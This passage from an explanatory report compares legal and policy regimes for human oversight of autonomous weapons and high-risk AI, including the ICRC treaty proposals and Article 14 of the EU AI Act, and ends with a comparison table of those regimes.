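The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or are too unpredictable for users to foresee their effects. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars (ICRC, 2026). They could not attack a bridge or a farmhouse, even if the enemy's use of it had made it a lawful target.

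Under these rules, Harpy could still attack military radars, subject to further limits. The quadcopters near Bakhmut could not search for soldiers, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia could not search for a propane tank. Human supervision would not make the last two uses permissible, because the proposed bans depend on the target, not on the human's role in the loop.

The further limits cover duration, area and scale of use. In its 2021 position, the ICRC also wanted to confine such weapons to situations without civilians and to require effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. That last requirement points to a human on the loop. The commander's drone over empty country would meet the limits on targets, area and time, but it would probably fail the supervision requirement because nobody can supervise it or call it back after takeoff.

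The proposal still does not require approval for each attack, but it addresses many concerns about control in advance by limiting when armed forces may attack without that approval. They would lose useful options, particularly against infantry and lawful targets in civilian buildings. The United States and Russia oppose any binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, so they are unlikely to accept limits this specific.

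### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out the most detailed human oversight duties of any of these regimes, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and much medical diagnosis. Another article requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

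The overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

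Article 14 combines the ideas behind the expert group's three labels without using the labels themselves. The choice not to use a system in a particular situation comes almost word for word from the 2019 guidelines' definition of human-in-command. Monitoring, overriding and stopping a system are tasks for a person on the loop. The power to disregard an output before acting on it also suits a person in the loop, such as a recruiter who reads the software's ranking and then decides whom to invite.

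For most high-risk systems, somebody must be able to intervene, but the article does not plainly require a person to examine every decision. In the hospital where software clears normal-looking mammograms and a radiologist audits a sample each month, staff would have to be able to monitor the software, overrule a result and switch it off. Whether the monthly audit is enough monitoring depends on what a regulator or court considers proportionate to the risk of a missed cancer.

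Only one rule in the article truly requires a human in the loop. When software remotely identifies someone by their face or other biometric data, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The article allows an exception where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the fields where a wrong match could do the most harm.

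The provision on automation bias offers limited protection because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden defects despite a warning. A company could train its staff about automation bias, keep records of the training and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the law in force since July 2026, also postponed the duties for high-risk AI. For uses such as recruitment and credit, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

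The military exclusion depends on how the technology is used, not on the technology itself. If a police force buys the person-recognition software from a military drone and uses it to find a suspect in a crowd, the Act can apply. An army that used the same software to choose whom to attack would have to follow the laws of war and its own national policy, but Article 14 would not require a stop button or a check by a second person.

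### The regimes compared

The table's out-of-the-loop column covers both systems that nobody can stop and systems that somebody could stop but nobody is watching. The last column covers only the first kind.

| Regime and status | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop | In command only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (Pentagon policy, under revision) | Allowed | Allowed; senior review unless exempt | Allowed, usually after senior review | Allowed, usually after senior review |
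| US nuclear policy (statute and 2022 posture review) | Required for carrying out a launch decision | Not enough | Ruled out | Not enough |
| British policy of 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if human involvement suits the context | Can be enough |
| NATO principles (political commitment) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if disengagement remains possible | Probably allowed on the same condition |
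| China's 2022 paper (negotiating position) | Allowed | Allowed if people can suspend the weapon | "Unacceptable" if the other features are present | Not "acceptable", but not clearly banned |
| Russia (negotiating position) | For each state to decide | For each state to decide | For each state to decide | For each state to decide |
| UN draft of December 2025 (later amended) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits, with self-deactivation |
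| Red Cross proposals | Allowed | Allowed against military objects, within limits | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (civil high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Required for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | The ability to monitor and stop is required | Hard to reconcile with the duty to monitor | Not enough |
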